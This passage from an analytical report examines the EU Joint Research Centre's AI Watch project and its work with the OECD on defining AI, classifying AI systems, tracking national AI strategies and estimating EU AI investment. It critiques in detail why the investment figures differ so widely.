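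The JRC's taxonomy draws yet another boundary, with searching and optimisation as core subdomains and keywords such as "genetic algorithm". AI Watch's figures can therefore include an organisation whose software is not AI under the Act. Most software that does meet the legal definition faces no requirements, so the JRC's count of AI companies is a poor guide to how many the Act regulates.

### The JRC's part in the OECD's work

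No public document shows that JRC staff helped write either OECD definition. The OECD's list of participants in its 2018 and 2019 expert group names two Commission officials, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger, but nobody from the JRC. The OECD's explanation of the 2023 revision credits member countries but names no individuals, so JRC staff could have commented without being mentioned.

JRC researchers' part in a related OECD project is much better documented. The *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022) gives policymakers a way to describe a particular AI system under five headings: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. A government could use it, for instance, to keep an inventory of the algorithms its agencies use. The working group of more than 60 experts included Emilia Gómez and Giuditta De Prato of the JRC, who both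 co-wrote its 2020 report on defining AI. Gómez also spoke at an OECD session on the framework in February 2021. OECD staff led the drafting, and the OECD credits no one from the JRC with drafting key sections.

The working group altered the 2019 definition for its own purposes, removing "decisions" from the outputs on the grounds that only humans make actual decisions. The 2023 definition includes decisions again. There is no record of what Gómez or De Prato thought of the change.

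The JRC's clearest contribution is the framework's nine-level scale of technical maturity, which the OECD credits to a JRC analysis that built on a NASA scale. When the OECD held a public consultation in June 2021, four JRC researchers, writing as individual experts and not for the Commission, objected that the OECD had adopted only half of their idea. *Comments to OECD framework for the classification of AI systems* (Tolan, Hupont and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system can reach the top level by being very specialised. For example, a speech recogniser with a small vocabulary may be fully mature and still fail in ordinary conversation. The researchers asked for a second scale to measure how general a system is, among other changes.

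| Request from Tolan and colleagues | Final OECD framework |
|---|---|
| A simple scale of generality, from narrow to broad | No scale, but a paragraph on criteria that can indicate generality |
| Make data quality a core criterion | Not adopted; still marked as hard to obtain information on |
| Make effects on well-being a core criterion | Adopted |
| Recognise that a system's task affects its data and model | Adopted |
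| Describe the team that developed the system | Not adopted |

The OECD may have made some of these changes because other people asked for them too, but the request about tasks is an exception. Tolan and colleagues had warned that reusing data for an unintended purpose "can cause a misalignment" between what a system should do and what the data train it to do. The final framework repeats this warning in nearly the same words, so the OECD almost certainly took it from them.

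## Tracking national strategies and investment with the OECD

The JRC could use its keywords to find companies and laboratories that work on AI, but its researchers mostly had to ask governments what they were doing. The EU's member states had promised under the 2018 Coordinated Plan to write national AI strategies, which AI Watch was to review. AI Watch also followed Europe's research and industrial capacity in AI, the spread of the technology and its effects on society.

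The OECD was building something similar on a wider scale. Its AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI, opened in February 2020 with policy research, statistics on AI and a database of policies from countries, territories and other bodies, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*. The Commission and the OECD agreed at once to keep their information "harmonized, consistent and up-to-date". The European Commission (2020) explained that AI was developing so fast that policymakers were struggling to keep up. There was probably also a practical reason, since most EU countries belong to the OECD and collecting the information separately would have meant asking the same ministries the same questions, and perhaps publishing different answers.

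The partners began with a common database, which held more than 300 policies and strategies from nearly 60 countries when they announced it. They also planned to share more data, design better ways of collecting it, and put AI Watch reports on the OECD's site.

### From questionnaire to published record

If a ministry pays for a hundred new doctoral places in AI, an official describes the scheme in STIP Compass, a survey in which the Commission and the OECD ask governments about their science, technology and innovation policies. JRC and OECD staff add information from public documents. The JRC then sorts the scheme into a policy area, here "human capital". Representatives of the member state check the chapter on their country and send corrections or additions. Finally, the report appears on the AI Watch portal and OECD.AI. *EC-OECD monitoring of AI developments* (Desruelle, 2021), written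 when Desruelle led AI Watch at the JRC, outlines most of these steps.

The other four policy areas were "from the lab to the market", networking, regulation and infrastructure. In *AI Watch*, Van Roy, Rossetti and colleagues (2021) chose areas that fitted both the Coordinated Plan and the OECD's recommendations to governments, so one database could serve both the EU and the OECD. The JRC and the OECD collected the policies together, and the JRC analysed them with contributions from the OECD. The OECD also used the database for its own report on how countries were applying its AI principles, as IEU Monitoring noted when announcing a joint webinar on the two reports.

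By June 2021 the database held over 650 policies from more than 60 countries and the EU, about twice as many as 16 months earlier. Some of that increase may have come from staff adding older policies, so it doesn't show that governments doubled their activity.

Twenty member states and Norway had published a national strategy by then. Finland had been first, in October 2017, and Slovenia was the latest, in May 2021. The other seven member states (Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Romania) were still drafting theirs. Five of the 20 had published their strategies since the JRC's first review of national strategies in 2020, and Cyprus, Finland and Germany had revised theirs.

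Two of the four authors in 2021, Karine Perset and Laura Galindo-Romero, worked for the OECD. Neither is among the four authors named in the next edition, *AI Watch. National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (Jorge Ricart, Van Roy and colleagues, 2022), though the OECD may still have supplied data. The 2022 edition also changed the framework, following the categories of the Coordinated Plan as revised in 2021. It aims to assess how far national strategies contribute to the plan's goals, which is harder than recording what each government has announced.

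### When governments approve their own record

The procedure's weak point is that governments both supply the information and approve the result. An official has good reason to list every scheme the ministry runs, but little reason to mention that one has stalled. In the doctoral example, the entry would show a hundred funded places but not necessarily how many students had taken them up, so a reader could easily mistake the plan for an outcome. One highlight Desruelle presented in 2021 was that all the countries covered "have ambitious plans", when seven member states had no published strategy.

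Validation helps with accuracy because an official can correct a wrong budget, point out that a programme has ended or add one that the researchers missed. Few researchers could do this unaided for 27 countries, whose documents are in more than 20 languages. Anyone can also use the public documents to confirm that a scheme exists. But officials are most likely to correct mistakes that make their government look bad, so the researchers have to catch mistakes that flatter it themselves. Validation also does not show whether a programme worked.

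Independent evaluations would help, but few are available. The OECD's later review, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that monitoring varied widely and that few member states had commissioned external evaluations. More than half said they had evaluated their strategies, but relatively few had published the results. Only 12 of the 27 had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. The rest paid for AI through individual ministries or broader digital programmes, which makes the spending hard to trace.

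For that review, OECD staff also followed up the questionnaire by interviewing officials from 23 member states, and asked about gaps and inconsistencies in their answers. However, governments validated the notes on their own countries, and many of the findings are counts of initiatives, such as 91 for AI in the public sector.

According to Desruelle, the strategy reports had three purposes: to provide an overview, to help governments compare their strategies and find areas for collaboration, and to support monitoring of the Coordinated Plan. A list of plans is enough for the first two, but monitoring requires finding out what the governments actually did.

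### Estimating investment from the top down

In 2018 the Commission called for €20 billion a year of public and private investment in AI in the EU, a goal the EU is now meant to reach by 2030. National accounts did not record AI investment separately, so JRC researchers had to estimate it.

They did so in two steps. First they collected figures for total spending on ten items across the whole economy, whether or not the spending had anything to do with AI. Then they multiplied each figure by an estimate of AI's share. The ten items fall into four groups:

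- skills: the pay of computing specialists and university teachers, and company training
- research and development (R&D)
- data and equipment: computer hardware, software and databases, and telecommunications equipment
- intangible assets: brand, design and organisational capital, meaning a firm's knowledge of how to run itself.

The JRC included brand and design in its list of AI investments because it treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can change the whole economy but only if firms also retrain people and reorganise their work. Its totals are therefore not comparable with the much narrower figures for venture capital in AI start-ups.

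The estimates depend most on the choice of AI shares. *AI Watch* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022), written by three officials from DG CNECT and three from the JRC, bases many of these shares on patents. For software, it uses AI's share of all patents in information and communications technology (ICT) worldwide, which is 1.31% in the high estimate, and applies it to every country. For computing specialists' pay, it uses recent AI graduates as a share of each country's specialists. The high estimate uses patents and scientific publications from 2010 to 2018, while the low one goes back to 2000, when AI was rarer.

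Evas and colleagues estimated that the EU invested between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in AI in 2020, or 64% to 80% of the goal. The private sector accounted for about two thirds. France and Germany each spent over €3 billion. Ireland came third with just over €2 billion, but they warn that multinational companies inflate the Irish figures by moving sales proceeds and assets to their subsidiaries there.

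These estimates were sensitive to small changes in method. A year earlier, Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski (2021), in *AI Watch*, had estimated 2019 investment at €7.9 billion to €9 billion. The growth figures in the 2022 report imply about €10.6 billion to €12.5 billion for the same year. One likely reason is that the later team estimated AI's share of R&D from scientific publications as well as patents, because many AI techniques cannot be patented. R&D made up 10% of the 2019 total in the earlier report and 30% of the 2020 total in the later one.

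### From €16 billion to €257 billion

*Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the EU invested €257 billion in AI in 2023, within a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. That is 16 times the JRC's high estimate for 2020 and almost 13 times the goal. OECD staff and consultants wrote the paper with two officials from the AI Office, the part of DG CNECT that helps enforce the AI Act. They kept the JRC's two steps and ten items but changed most of the AI shares.

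| | Evas and colleagues | Fonteneau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latest year | 2020 | 2023 |
| AI share of software spending | 1.31% in every country | 0% to 133%, depending on the country |
| Average AI share of computing specialists | 1.05% | 15.6% |
| EU total | €12.7 billion to €16 billion | €220 billion to €294 billion |
| Compared with the €20 billion goal | 64% to 80% | 11 to 15 times |

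German software spending shows how much the shares matter. Fonteneau and colleagues put Germany's investment in AI software and databases at €6,077 million in 2023, using an AI share of 20.5%. Total German spending on software and databases must therefore have been about €29.6 billion:

€6,077 million ÷ 0.205 ≈ €29,640 million

With the JRC's share, the same spending gives a much smaller figure:

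€29,640 million × 0.0131 ≈ €388 million

One method attributes €6.1 billion of Germany's software spending to AI, and the other less than €0.4 billion. Part of the gap is reasonable, because the JRC's share is a worldwide average that ends in 2018, while the later share is for Germany in 2021. But the definitions also differ. Fonteneau and colleagues defined AI patents and ICT patents separately, so an AI patent need not count as an ICT patent, and a country can have more AI patents than ICT patents.

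Lithuania's AI share is 133%, so the method gives it €1,738 million of investment in AI software, which is impossible because its total software spending was only about €1,304 million. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so their AI software investment comes out as zero, which cannot be right either.

Even where the shares look sensible, the method assumes that AI makes up the same share of spending as it does of patents. If a fifth of software patents involve AI, a fifth of software spending counts as AI investment. This probably overstates AI investment, because patents cover new inventions, while companies also spend a great deal on renewing ordinary software. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not be accurate and that this has "large implications for the results".

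The largest item, at €101 billion, is the pay of computing specialists. There were no direct figures for how many of them work on AI, so Fonteneau and colleagues divided the number of university places on programmes with AI content by the number of computing specialists with a degree in each country. They took the number of places from the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch Index 2021* (2022), a set of indicators on the AI landscape, industry, R&D, technology and society. By this measure, 57% of Romania's specialists work on AI. But the measure counts university places rather than people in jobs, and not everyone who studies some AI goes on to work on it.

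The stated range of €220 billion to €294 billion gives a false sense of precision, because it comes from varying the shares only moderately around their original values. A second set of shares lowered the total by just 6%, but it still relied heavily on patents and the same count of university places.

### Has the EU met its goal?

*What gets measured gets managed*, an OECD blog post on the new method, says the goal was "largely met in 2023". On these figures, that is a strange understatement. In the same series, investment in data and equipment alone was about €20 billion in 2015, so by this measure the EU had met the goal three years before the Commission set it.

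The R&D figures confirm that the method, rather than growth, accounts for most of the jump. Fonteneau and colleagues' figures imply that the EU spent about €30 billion on AI R&D in 2019, while those of Evas and colleagues imply less than €4 billion for the same year.

The JRC's method, by contrast, would probably give too low a figure for 2023, because a patent share that ends in 2018 would miss the boom in generative AI. Even so, Evas and colleagues expected investment to pass €30 billion by 2025 if growth continued at a similar rate. Both methods therefore suggest that the EU will meet the goal before 2030, if it has not already. They give very different amounts, and neither is reliable enough to establish the correct one.

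Better figures may come from national statistical offices. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted new rules for national accounts that include AI as a type of asset for the first time. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under these rules by 2029 or 2030, around the time of the EU's deadline.

### The OECD's review and the end of AI Watch

The AI Watch monitoring project ran from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch*, and nobody has updated the data in its dashboards since 2020. The website is still online and lists new JRC publications, but it now covers the JRC's AI research in general. The JRC launched AI Watch's successor, the Scientific AI Hub, in 2025.

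The OECD carried out the next major review of the Coordinated Plan under an agreement with DG CNECT and with EU funding. The European Commission (2026) lists three tasks: to assess what member states had done under the revised plan, to estimate AI investment, and to study the use of AI in important sectors. The investment estimate, published in September 2025, was €257 billion.

The OECD published its assessment of the member states that November. It surveyed all 27 governments in 2024 and found that 24 had adopted a national strategy, four more than in June 2021, while the other three were developing one. Most had taken the Coordinated Plan into account, but domestic priorities largely determined what went into the strategies. National authorities wanted more practical guidance on how to achieve the plan's aims. The OECD found little structured cooperation across borders, except in areas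 such as cloud computing, supercomputing and health.

The OECD published a second volume, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in February. It is about agriculture, health, manufacturing and mobility, and draws on published research, interviews and workshops. It is closer to a study of results than the first volume, since it covers how people in each sector use AI as well as what governments have promised. The Commission used it as a starting point for workshops under the Apply AI Strategy, its October 2025 plan to get more companies and public bodies to use AI.

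The JRC had at most an indirect part in these reviews. The OECD team used its earlier framework for estimating investment and its data on university places, but the JRC had no evident say in how they were used. It was not a party to the agreement, and the OECD thanks officials from the AI Office but nobody from the JRC in both the investment paper and the first volume.

In *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026), the JRC takes credit for co-leading AI Watch and comparing national strategies, but it does not claim the reviews as its own work either. Its contribution to the Apply AI Strategy is a framework for adopting AI in public administration. *Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and colleagues, 2026) covers this subject. Luca Tangi also co-wrote the 2022 edition on national strategies. Two of his co-authors on the 2026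 paper, A. André and M. Daoud, appear to be the AI Office officials who worked on the OECD's investment paper, so the JRC and the AI Office evidently still work together.

The Commission plans an AI Observatory to follow AI's effects on industries and jobs. In May 2026 it still described the Observatory as "upcoming". The Observatory will first track public and private investment using the method developed with the OECD, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *European Commission has Launched the Apply Artificial Intelligence Alliance*. The Commission also intends to propose a new investment target based on this monitoring.

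Before it does, it would be wise to replace the patent shares. In Fonteneau and colleagues' series, investment in data and equipment fell in 2023, largely because AI's share of patents had fallen. If a target were based on this method, a country could appear to cut its AI investment even though its actual spending had not fallen.
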